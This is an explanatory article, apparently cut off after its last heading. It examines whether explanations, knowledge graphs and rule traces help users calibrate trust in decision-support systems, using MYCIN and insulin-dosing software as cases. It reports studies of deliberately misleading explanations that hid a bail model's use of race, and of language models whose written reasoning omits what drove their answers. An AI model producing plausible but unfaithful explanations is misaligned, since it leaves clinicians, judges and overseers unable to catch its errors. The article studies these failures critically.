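# Do Explanations and Knowledge Graphs Improve Trust and Human Control in Personalised Decision Support?

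## Recommendations, explanations, trust and control

A decision-support system is software that advises a person who, at least officially, makes the final decision. The support is personalised when the advice depends on data about one individual, such as the films a viewer has watched or a patient's blood sugar. Many of these systems also give reasons for their advice. Designers hope these reasons will lead people to follow good advice, reject bad advice and correct the system when it is wrong.

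Recommenders are the kind of decision support that most people encounter daily. Netflix's is a low-stakes example, since a poor recommendation wastes an evening at most. According to its help pages, Netflix estimates how likely a member is to enjoy each title from the member's viewing history and ratings, the behaviour of members with similar tastes, and facts about the title such as its genre, actors and release year. It also uses the time of day, the device and how long the member watched, but not age or gender. The titles the member is most likely to enjoy appear at the top of the page and at the left of each row. What the member then starts, finishes or rates feeds into later estimates.

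The stakes are higher for a program that advises on insulin doses, because too little insulin leaves blood sugar high and too much can push it dangerously low. Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, tried one such program, GlucoTab, on 30 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Graz, Austria. (Two of the authors work for the company that makes GlucoTab.) When staff register a patient, the program calculates a total daily dose from age, kidney function and body weight. It assigns half to a long-acting insulin and half to a fast-acting insulin taken with meals. A doctor confirms the total once a day, and nurses receive a suggestion after each of four daily glucose measurements. Both doctors and nurses may overrule the program.

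### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

A doctor who doubts GlucoTab's starting dose can check which of three facts about the patient produced it. Models like this are readable, meaning that their own structure, such as a formula, a short decision tree or a list of rules, shows how they reach an output. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a dosing adviser that uses a neural network trained on hospital records. The network recommends a dose using too many calculations for a person to follow. A separate method, based on Shapley values (which divide a prediction among its inputs), then lists the ten inputs with the largest estimated influence. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model has given its output.

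The usual objection to using readable models everywhere, which He and colleagues raise, is that simple models may do badly on complex problems. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2018 that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and that these often lose no accuracy. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) agrees with her about data in rows and columns, but not about images or free text. Readable models are sometimes less accurate. In a comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and the readable one 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. When the gap is that small, the choice depends mostly on how much it matters that the reasons shown are the ones the model actually used.

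A convincing explanation may well not reflect how a system produced its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities that researchers had tended to conflate. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a person. Either can occur without the other. They give the worrying example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. The judge would have been better off with no explanation, because the need to question a bare score is more obvious.

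Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it is faithful. If they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Better user decisions do not show faithfulness either, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. Imagine software that highlights the words behind each of its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstated what the model had used. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

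Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires running the model. One common test erases the inputs the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes; if it does not, the ranking was wrong. Readable models need testing too. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each word draws on the others, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Similar doubts apply to the reasoning that newer language models write out before answering. *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers studies in which the written steps left out factors that had affected the answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant steps still answered correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be faithful in every case, and prefer to ask how faithful it is and for which inputs.

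### What a knowledge graph can add

One response is to tie the reasons to stored facts. A knowledge graph is a store of facts in the form of triples, each of which links two entities by a named relation. Three triples are enough for a small film recommendation:

- (Ana, watched, *Mother's Day*)
- (*Mother's Day*, stars, Kate Hudson)
- (*Almost Famous*, stars, Kate Hudson)

A path is a chain of triples that links two entities. Here, one path runs from Ana to *Mother's Day* to Kate Hudson to *Almost Famous*, with the last triple read backwards. A template turns it into a sentence: "Because it stars Kate Hudson, like *Mother's Day*, which you watched." The explanation is grounded, in that Ana can check whether each link is true. But she cannot tell from the sentence whether Kate Hudson affected the recommendation. That depends on what the software did with the graph, and there are three possibilities.

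The recommender may use the graph as input. Software first converts each entity into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that entities with similar connections get similar lists. The recommender then combines these numbers with viewing histories and any other data it has. The facts in the graph influence the result, often for the better, but they are blended into the calculation, so no particular path through the graph accounts for the recommendation of *Almost Famous*.

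Alternatively, the model may search the graph. It starts at Ana, moves from triple to triple, and recommends a film it reaches. These path-finding recommenders produce the film and the path in the same operation.

Alternatively, the system may use the graph only after it has chosen a film. Some other model picks *Almost Famous*, perhaps because people with Ana's habits liked it, and a second program then looks for a path in the graph that connects Ana to the film. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*, object that such explanations often don't match how the model decided. In a graph with thousands of actors, directors and genres, almost any two films have some connection, so the program would probably have found a plausible path to a bad recommendation as well.

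Only the search ties the path to the recommendation by construction, and even then the path shows the route the model took but much less about why it took that route. Hundreds of paths may lead away from Ana, and the scores that led the model to choose this one usually come from a neural network that nobody can interpret. Many path-finding systems also start from embeddings, so the graph plays two roles at once. Unless its designers prevent it, a model that builds paths piece by piece, as a language model builds text, can also produce links that are not in the graph.

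### Trust, reliance and a hundred cases

Increasing trust is a common but poor goal for explanations, even good ones, because people's behaviour can differ from their trust. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether people follow the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

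More reliance is not always better. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets out a common definition, under which reliance is appropriate when people agree with the system where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. The corresponding attitude is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand. A high average opinion of a system that is usually right is not calibrated trust, because it doesn't help people spot the cases where the system is wrong. The Graz trial shows the limits of raw acceptance rates. Nurses accepted 99.5% of the long-acting doses that GlucoTab suggested and about 85% of the mealtime ones, which Aberer and colleagues read as a sign of confidence in the system. Without an independent verdict on each dose, these rates fit careful checking and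 habit equally well.

In a hypothetical example, a system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. One group of users sees only the advice, and a comparable group also sees explanations. Because each case has only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 70 (87.5%) | 76 (95%) |
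| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 17 (85%) |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 70 + 8 = 78 | 76 + 3 = 79 |
| Gap between the two rates of following | 27.5 points | 10 points |

With explanations, accuracy rose from 78 to 79, but overreliance rose from 60% to 85%. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would consider the explanations a modest success. The gap in the last row, which measures how well users tell good advice from bad, shrank by almost two thirds. Users agreed more often with both good and bad advice, 93 times in total instead of 82. Because the system is right four times in five, the extra agreement raised accuracy slightly, gaining six correct decisions and losing five. Users who accepted all 100 answers without thinking would have scored 80, better than either group.

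The gain also depends on the system's accuracy. If the same users, with the same habits, used a system that is right in only 60 of 100 cases, those without explanations would make 68.5 correct decisions on average and those with explanations 63. Below about 77% accuracy, these explanations reduce the number of correct decisions. They may do harm above that level too if some errors are more serious than others. Avoiding six unnecessary corrections, for example, does not make up for five overdoses that a nurse would otherwise have caught.

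Real data can show a similar but weaker pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right for 75% of the listings. Written explanations raised how often participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants followed wrong advice 60.0% of the time without explanations and 62.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Correct decisions rose by about three percentage points, but there was no sign that participants had become better at telling correct advice from wrong.

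In a part of the same experiment closer to the invented case, some participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. They followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but caught fewer of the errors (35.8% against 41.9%). Participants had relied too little on the advice to begin with. When they overruled it, it had been right two thirds of the time, and every group would have done better by always following it. Agreeing more often was therefore an improvement, but they had not become better at telling right advice from wrong, and accuracy alone could not have shown the difference.

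A person who ends up agreeing with wrong advice may have given in to it, or may have made the same mistake independently. To distinguish these cases, participants in most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed answer before seeing the advice and can revise their answer afterwards. The invented figures, like those from the car experiment, cover only the final decision, so they show that the user and the system were both wrong but not whether the advice caused the user's mistake.

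### Three parts of human control

Discernment alone does not give a person control. People control a decision-support system to the extent that they can notice an error, change the decision, and change what the system does next. They can have some of these abilities without the others. A nurse may see that a dose is too high for a patient who has stopped eating and lower it, but the dosing rule stays the same until somebody with access to the software rewrites it. Ana can easily ignore *Almost Famous*. But if her sister borrowed the account and the system wrongly inferred that Ana loves Kate Hudson, Ana needs a way to remove that inference, or the same sort of film will keep turning up. A button that removes it is of little use if nothing on the screen lets her discover the mistake.

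Researchers can test each part in a different way. They can plant errors and count how many people find them, or record decisions before and after the advice. They can also let users make a correction and compare the system's later output with what it would have produced without the correction.

A satisfaction score records how people felt about an explanation. A fluent explanation can leave them satisfied even when they miss an error, accept the wrong dose and press a button that has no effect. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 articles with user studies of explanations and sorted their measurements into six categories. Five rest mainly on what participants report about themselves. The sixth covers actions such as clicking on an explanation or spending time looking at it, which show attention and little else.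 Satisfaction came up ten times, while scrutability, defined as users' ability to correct the system's reasoning or its record of their preferences, came up three times. In the survey's sample question for scrutability, people rate whether a display lets them judge if the system is right, and they can agree that it does without having corrected anything.

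## MYCIN: explaining advice by showing the rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. Users could question the advice step by step, back to the answers they had typed in themselves. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how this worked. They expected both experts and non-experts to accept a program's advice more readily if the program could explain its actions.

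MYCIN is a rule-based system that stores its medical knowledge as if-then rules, which the researchers drew up with medical experts. Under Rule 009, for example, if laboratory tests show that an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*, a group that includes one cause of meningitis. The rule gives this conclusion a weight of 0.8, where 1 means certainty.

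### Reasoning backwards from a goal

MYCIN starts with a goal and looks for rules that could achieve it, a method called backward chaining. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism from a patient's blood. Rule 003 can identify the organism once MYCIN has worked out which family it belongs to, so the family becomes the next goal. Rule 037 assigns the organism to the family of *E. coli* if it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. No rule can determine where the patient caught the infection, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

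Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN then displays Rule 037 and separates the three conditions it has already established from the one still open. A second WHY moves up a step, to Rule 003 and the goal of naming the organism. The doctor can also move down by typing HOW, for example to see how MYCIN established that the organism grows with or without oxygen. MYCIN then shows Rule 027. For the staining result, it shows that the doctor supplied the result in answer to question 11. These explanations come from a record that MYCIN builds during the consultation. For each goal, the record holds the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, and why any rule failed.

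The explanations are faithful almost by construction. The rules use only 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the sentence on the screen is a translation of the code that ran. The exception is the procedure that selects and applies the rules. Scott and colleagues wrote their own knowledge of this procedure into the explanation routines instead of making the routines read its code. If somebody had later changed the procedure without updating the routines, the explanations could have become wrong.

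A doctor can use the record to find mistakes. William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor says no. From this answer MYCIN concludes, with certainty, that the patient's immune system is not suppressed, and then that the patient has not received steroids. It never asks about steroids directly, although they would have pointed to different bacteria. Afterwards the doctor can ask whether MYCIN considered steroids and trace the reply back to the compromised-host question, number 23. A doctor who had forgotten the patient's steroid tablets could see where the error came in.

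### The tetracycline rule

Clancey had tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules in a tutoring program called GUIDON, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. Most of his article is about what the rules leave out. His best example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight, which exists because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN doesn't contain that reason, so it can show that it applied the rule and that a patient is six, but not why the rule is a good one.

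The omission matters most when the rule is wrong for the patient. If an infection could kill a child, stained teeth are the lesser harm, and the doctor may have to prescribe tetracycline anyway. Clancey argues that people can break a rule sensibly only if they understand the assumptions behind it. A doctor who knew only the rule could not recognise this child as an exception.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. The experts had not been careless. The steps between a child's age and the choice of drug are the same in every ordinary case, so neither the doctor nor the program needs to go through them. A trace of the program's calculation could not have recovered the reason for the rule, because the calculation never used it.

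A designer could store the reason next to the rule. The explanation would then include a reason that played no part in producing the advice, and checking it would require medical evidence because the program's record could not confirm it. A stored reason can also be convincing but false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because the bacteria eat the glucose. Clancey notes that biologists have discredited that account, although it still helps students remember a useful sign.

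The rules also don't show why MYCIN works in the order it does. Whether it asks about alcoholism or steroids first depends on which rule somebody entered first. Elsewhere the order is deliberate, as in a rule that checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, but MYCIN has no record of that assumption.

Later researchers divided explanations into three types along similar lines, which Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, set out. Take a six-year-old with an infection:

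- A **trace** reports the steps the system took: the patient is six, and a rule excludes tetracycline below the age of eight.
- A **justification** gives the reason behind a step: tetracycline would permanently stain the child's teeth.
- A **strategic explanation** describes the overall plan: find the cause of the infection first, then choose a drug.

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands produced traces. Clancey called the medical reasons "support" and the plan "strategy". He also added "structure", meaning classifications, such as common and unusual causes of a disease, that link a general plan to the relevant rules.

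To make the plan explicit, Clancey and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN. One of its general rules is to pursue the unusual causes of a disease if there are any. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), NEOMYCIN used its written strategy to decide which medical rules to apply, and could draw on it in its explanations. The reorganisation took many hours with the rules' original writers, who had to help work out what individual conditions were for. This limited human control, because although any doctor could read one of MYCIN's rules in English, changing it safely required knowledge that only its writers had.

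Ten years later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, no longer thought of a justification as objective proof that a rule is correct. People can find reasons for and against almost any rule as circumstances change, so he wanted justifications to record the shortcomings of earlier versions. He would also have taught with MYCIN differently, first showing students cases it handled well and then challenging them to find new cases in the clinic that it failed on and to explain why. That exercise practises the skill a user needs to reject bad advice, while reading good explanations may not.

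### Which explanations people accept

Clancey's argument suggests that users should find justifications more helpful than traces. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) compared traces, justifications and strategic explanations in a laboratory experiment. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system, and the researchers measured how the system's explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about those conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

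The participants were professionals working on their own kind of problem, which is a strength, but 20 people are few to compare three types of explanation. The larger difficulty is that the study measured acceptance, which does not show calibrated trust, since a justification that persuaded the auditors of a wrong conclusion would have counted as effective. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, the consequences are serious, and nobody can readily verify whether a decision was correct. In such fields it is also hard to know whether greater acceptance is an improvement.

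Gönül and colleagues showed that acceptance can easily change for reasons other than the quality of the advice. They gave 116 business students in Ankara 30 graphs on paper, each with a forecast of the next value and a range meant to contain that value 95% of the time. Each forecast came with an explanation that was either short or long, and either confident or hesitant. The researchers measured acceptance by how little the students altered the forecast. Students accepted the ranges more when the explanations were long and confident. All the students saw the same forecasts, so the confident tone made them follow the advice more closely without making the advice any better.

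The researchers had a good reason to want more acceptance. In earlier experiments, students had ignored a system's good advice even when real money was at stake and they could see that the system was outperforming them. Greater acceptance can help then, as it did in the used-car experiment, but the same wording would presumably make a bad forecast more persuasive too. It is also unclear how much the effect depends on the type of explanation. Gönül and colleagues describe an earlier forecasting experiment by Lawrence and others in which acceptance increased with both a technical account of the method, which is close to a trace, and a plain account of what the forecast meant, which is close to a justification.

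### Explanations with defined parts

Designers who can choose between several types of explanation need a way to specify which one a system should give. One option is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and the relations they can have. An ontology defines the terms "patient", "drug" and "takes", while a knowledge graph might record that a certain patient takes steroids.

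Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, in *Explanation Ontology*, apply this idea to explanations themselves. Their ontology links an explanation to the recommendation it concerns, the knowledge it draws on, and the user's question and situation. It also links the recommendation to the method that produced it. The ontology covers 15 types of explanation from the research literature and states what each requires. A scientific explanation, for example, needs evidence from published research, and a case-based one needs the earlier cases it relies on. Software can work out an explanation's type from a description of its parts. Designers can also check which types their available data and methods could support.

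For someone debugging a system, the ontology is more useful than MYCIN's record in one respect, because it can cover explanations that combine a learned model with stored medical facts. But recording which method produced an explanation does not make the explanation faithful. If a post-hoc method misidentifies what influenced a model, the ontology will classify the mistaken explanation the same way it would a correct one.

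Chari and colleagues represented five applications in finance, food and healthcare, and tested whether the ontology could answer questions that a system designer might ask. This supports their claim that it can describe many kinds of explanation, but it doesn't show that patients or doctors make better decisions with the results. The evidence from users is about their preferences. In the group's earlier work, physicians preferred explanations that they could question and explore to a model's own explanation alone. Chari and colleagues also cite research in which experts, who already knew the underlying theory, did not always appreciate having it added to explanations. For example, the justification for the tetracycline rule may help a student understand it but only slow down a paediatrician.

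### Explanations fitted to the user

Clancey had seen the same problem. A justification can always go deeper, from stained teeth to bone to chemical bonding, and the right place to stop depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* goes further and argues that a system whose users differ in knowledge or goals needs a model of each user. A nurse, a specialist and a patient could then get different explanations of the same advice. Its argument is mainly conceptual. It starts from an account of what makes an explanation good and works out how knowledge of the user would affect each part.

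Explanations for non-experts can be too simple. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) suggest in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* that lay users may prefer an explanation that is easier to understand even if it is less accurate. But they also report a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which completeness seemed to matter more than strict accuracy for users' understanding of a system, and oversimplified explanations damaged trust.

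Experts are not easy to satisfy either. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts rated three types of computer-generated arguments for a diagnosis. Most gave all three low scores when asked whether they would explain a case to a colleague in a similar way. The ratings concern style and content, so an argument might still help a doctor catch an error even if no doctor would use it with a colleague.

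Fitting explanations to users also weakens the link to the system's reasoning that made MYCIN's explanations faithful. Confalonieri and colleagues explain that designers made explanations more flexible by separating the part of the program that explains from the part that reasons. Explanations can then vary in detail and read more naturally, but they can also omit a rule that decided the case or include a reason the system never used. Learned models make this separation harder to avoid because they have no readable rules to print. Hand-written rules have since returned in supporting roles, such as medical limits on what a learned model's explanation may contain and logical rules inside recommenders.

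## Insulin dosing: a post-hoc explanation corrected by doctors

Doctors at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai have used the insulin-dosing network from He and colleagues since December 2022 and can open its explanations with a click. When the researchers first generated these explanations, only about half of the items fully satisfied diabetes specialists. The specialists then helped the researchers correct the explanation method using medical rules, but the researchers did not change the network. In MYCIN, by contrast, one set of medical rules produced both the advice and the explanation.

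The network's average error was 0.997 units of insulin on the records of 1,275 inpatients at Zhongshan and 1.116 units on the records of 292 patients at two other Shanghai hospitals.

### Dividing a dose between two features

The explanations are feature attributions. A feature is a single input, such as weight or yesterday's pre-breakfast glucose. An attribution gives each feature a share of the difference between this patient's dose and a reference dose. The best-known way to set the shares is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

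Take an invented dosing model with two features:

| | Normal weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose | 6 units | 7 units |
| High glucose | 9 units | 12 units |

A patient with high glucose and high weight gets 12 units of insulin, compared with a reference dose of 6. High glucose alone adds 3 units and high weight alone adds 1. Having both adds another 2.

The Shapley value divides all six units by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes. If glucose comes first, it raises the dose from 6 to 9 units, and weight then raises it from 9 to 12, so each contributes 3. If weight comes first, it contributes 1 and glucose contributes 5. On average, glucose contributes 4 units and weight 2. The shares add up to the whole difference of 6, a property called efficiency or completeness.

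These two numbers don't show the interaction. A doctor who reads that high glucose contributed 4 units might expect a patient with high glucose and normal weight to get 10 units, but the model gives 9.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposed a measure that shows interactions separately from individual effects. Its second-order version assigns each feature the amount it adds to the reference dose by itself, here 3 and 1. It assigns each pair the amount the two features add together beyond their separate effects, here 12 − 9 − 7 + 6 = 2. In a model with more features, the method calculates the pair's amount for every order in which the features can be added, with those that precede both already in place, and averages the results.

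He and colleagues chose the Shapley-Taylor index partly because its shares add up. However, the formula in their article is that of an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, which lacks this property, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) confirms. The older measure gives each feature its full Shapley value and then gives the pair a share on top:

| | Shapley value | Shapley-Taylor index | Shapley interaction index |
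|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| High weight | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both together | none | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 8 |

With the printed formula, the shares in the explanation would add up to 8 units when the difference being explained is 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the excess varies with the number of interacting features, so there is no simple way to correct for it. The printed formula may be a mistake, since the hospital's software estimates the shares differently, but it leaves some doubt about what a figure on the doctor's screen means.

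These shares also depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. A dosing network cannot leave glucose blank, so the explanation method has to supply a value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes several ways to do this. One is to insert a reference value, such as normal glucose, regardless of the patient's other features. Another is to average the network's doses over patients who share the features that are present. Suppose half of the heavy patients on a ward also have high glucose. For "high weight, glucose absent", inserting normal glucose gives 7 units, while averaging over the heavy patients gives 9.5, halfway between 7 for normal glucose and 12 for high glucose. The two methods therefore produce different shares, and neither set is mistaken.

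### Estimating the shares

Two features require only four doses, but 20 features have more than a million combinations, so practical methods work from a sample. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes the two most prominent methods. Both make altered copies of the case, run the model on every copy, and fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME counts copies more heavily the closer they are to the original case, using a distance measure that its designers chose by judgement. SHAP sets how much each copy counts so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Neither method needs access to the model's internals.

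The Zhongshan method follows the same steps, with a coefficient for each feature and each pair of features. The fitting procedure would ordinarily choose the coefficients that best reproduce the network's doses, but He and colleagues added penalties for coefficients that conflict with medical knowledge. The procedure now minimises the sum of the penalties and the mismatch with the network's doses. A multiplier sets how much each penalty counts.

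In repeated reviews, three specialists compared sample explanations with clinical guidelines, checking the feature, direction and size of each item. Engineers turned the agreed objections into penalties, and the reviews continued until the specialists found nothing that contradicted medical common sense. Some penalties discourage explanations that treat a rise in glucose as a reason for less insulin, or a change in other diabetes drugs as a reason to change the dose in the wrong direction. Others reduce the influence of missing records and favour the glucose readings most relevant to each injection. The rest cover how glucose and earlier insulin doses may combine.

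One patient's case shows the effect of that last group. The day before, staff had cut the patient's lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre, which suggests the patient needed more insulin. But the original explanation listed this combination of a lower dose and higher glucose as a reason to give less insulin. The corrected explanation lists it as a reason to give more. The recommended dose was the same both times, because the penalties change only the explanation's formula, not the network.

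Three endocrinologists then rated the original and corrected explanations of 40 cases, without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of items that passed increasingly strict tests.

| Items with | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant feature | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| A relevant feature and the right direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| A relevant feature, the right direction and a suitable size | 52.5% | 74.3% |

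The original explanations usually listed sensible features, but in about a quarter of the items a relevant feature pushed the dose in the wrong direction. The correction removed many of these errors, although about a quarter of the items still failed the strictest test.

This is good evidence that the explanations became more plausible, but not that they became more faithful to the network, because the endocrinologists judged them only against medical guidance.

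### Can the correction hide a fault?

In principle, the correction can hide a fault in the network, as another invented case shows. Suppose the network wrongly takes away 1 unit of insulin when a patient's glucose has risen. An explanation fitted only to the network gives the rise a coefficient of −1. With an added penalty of nine times the square of any negative coefficient, the procedure chooses the coefficient *a* that minimises (*a* + 1)² + 9*a*², which is −0.1. The network still takes away a whole unit, but the explanation shows only a tenth of it. The screen lists only the ten largest items, so the rise in glucose might well drop off the list, and the doctor would lose the best clue to the fault.

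It is unclear whether this has happened at Zhongshan. In the lunchtime example, the original explanation was estimated from a sample of altered records, so its minus sign may have been an estimation error. The medical penalty would then have brought the explanation closer to the network's actual behaviour, because sound background knowledge can improve an estimate made from limited data. Alternatively, the network may really have lowered the dose because of the combination, in which case the correction concealed a fault. This could be tested by editing the record so that glucose no longer rises and running the network again. If the recommended dose went up, the fault would be real.

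He and colleagues do not report a test of this kind for the corrected explanations. They did scramble the values of individual features to see which ones the network depended on, and earlier insulin doses stood out, as they do in the explanations. That supports the choice of features for patients in general. It cannot confirm the plus and minus signs in one patient's explanation, because scrambling shows how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the dose.

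Their comparison with other methods raises the same problem. SHAP showed no significant relation between patients' ages and age's contribution to the dose. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature between a reference case and the patient, showed no such relation for kidney function. He and colleagues count both results against the methods because the results contradict medical knowledge. But if the network ignores age, a faithful explanation should show that age had no effect, and a doctor would want to know that the network ignored it.

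An experiment with law students shows how far a constrained explanation can mislead people. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 students which facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers built a model that did the opposite and generated three explanations of it, with different constraints on which facts could appear. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

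Only 9.1% of participants who saw the actual rules trusted the model, compared with 88% of those whose explanation left out race and gender and included jail terms and missed court dates. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The misleading explanation matched the model's predictions in 98.2% of test cases, which was possible because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information as race and gender. Good agreement between an explanation and a model therefore does not show that they use the same features. Even if the corrected Zhongshan formula still predicts the network's doses well, it may not use the same features as the network.

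Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead and the Zhongshan specialists wanted the explanations to be right, but the penalty works the same way whatever the intention. It distorts the explanation most where the network departs from medical knowledge, which is where a doctor most needs an accurate one. If engineers instead applied the same medical knowledge to the network during training, the dose would change along with the explanation.

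Letting people ask questions may also help. Six other students could explore the bail model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

### Eight clinicians, forty patients

He and colleagues also tested whether the corrected explanations improved dosing. Four junior clinicians, with one to three years of experience, and four with more experience chose doses for the same 40 patients three times, first without help, then with the network's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers measured error as the average difference between the chosen dose and the one three specialists had agreed on.

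| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dose error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The error fell from 1.14 to 0.89 units overall, a statistically significant drop that came mainly from the junior clinicians. It fell by 0.13 units when the clinicians saw the recommended dose and by another 0.12 when they saw the explanation, but neither step was significant on its own. The share of doses that moved in the same direction as the specialists' dose and came within 20% of it rose from 81.9% to 84.8% with the explanation, but this change was not significant.

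He and colleagues suggest that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, since the dose alone did little to improve accuracy. These figures do not support that, because the comparison that isolates the explanation is between 1.01 and 0.89, and the difference could be due to chance. However, eight clinicians are too few to rule out a useful effect.

The fixed order of the rounds is a bigger problem than the sample size. Every clinician saw the explanations last, when assessing the same patients for the third time. The researchers did not tell them that the cases would repeat, but some may have remembered a case or improved with practice. Practice could produce the same steady decline in error as the explanations. He and colleagues list the fixed order as a limitation and expect its effect to be minor, but their design cannot test this. A larger experiment that randomised the order would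 separate the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

Clinicians' confidence rose more clearly than their accuracy. Adding the explanation made even the senior clinicians significantly more confident, although their dosing hardly changed. The averages do not show whether clinicians became more confident in their good decisions or in their mistakes.

The averages also combine good and bad recommendations, so they don't measure overreliance or underreliance. They don't show what would have happened to the patients either. The network learned from doses set by experts, so clinicians who followed it would tend to move closer to expert opinion, whatever the effect on blood sugar.

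In a smaller test with ten cases, the researchers checked whether the clinicians responded to the content of the explanations or just to having one. Without warning the clinicians, they kept the recommended doses but shuffled the explanations, so that one feature might appear with another's effect. Specialists made sure that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible situation. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were the most vulnerable.

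The content of the explanations evidently mattered, which counts against the idea that any explanation would have worked. The benefit score combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so it is harder to tell what went wrong. If a doctor sensibly becomes less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation, the score may count that as harm.

The shuffled explanations were also implausible by design, but the danger with penalties is that a bad dose will come with an explanation that looks medically sound. Testing for that requires pairing wrong advice with convincing reasons, which is closer to the later trials in which researchers gave doctors deliberately faulty models.

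### Disagreement and deception

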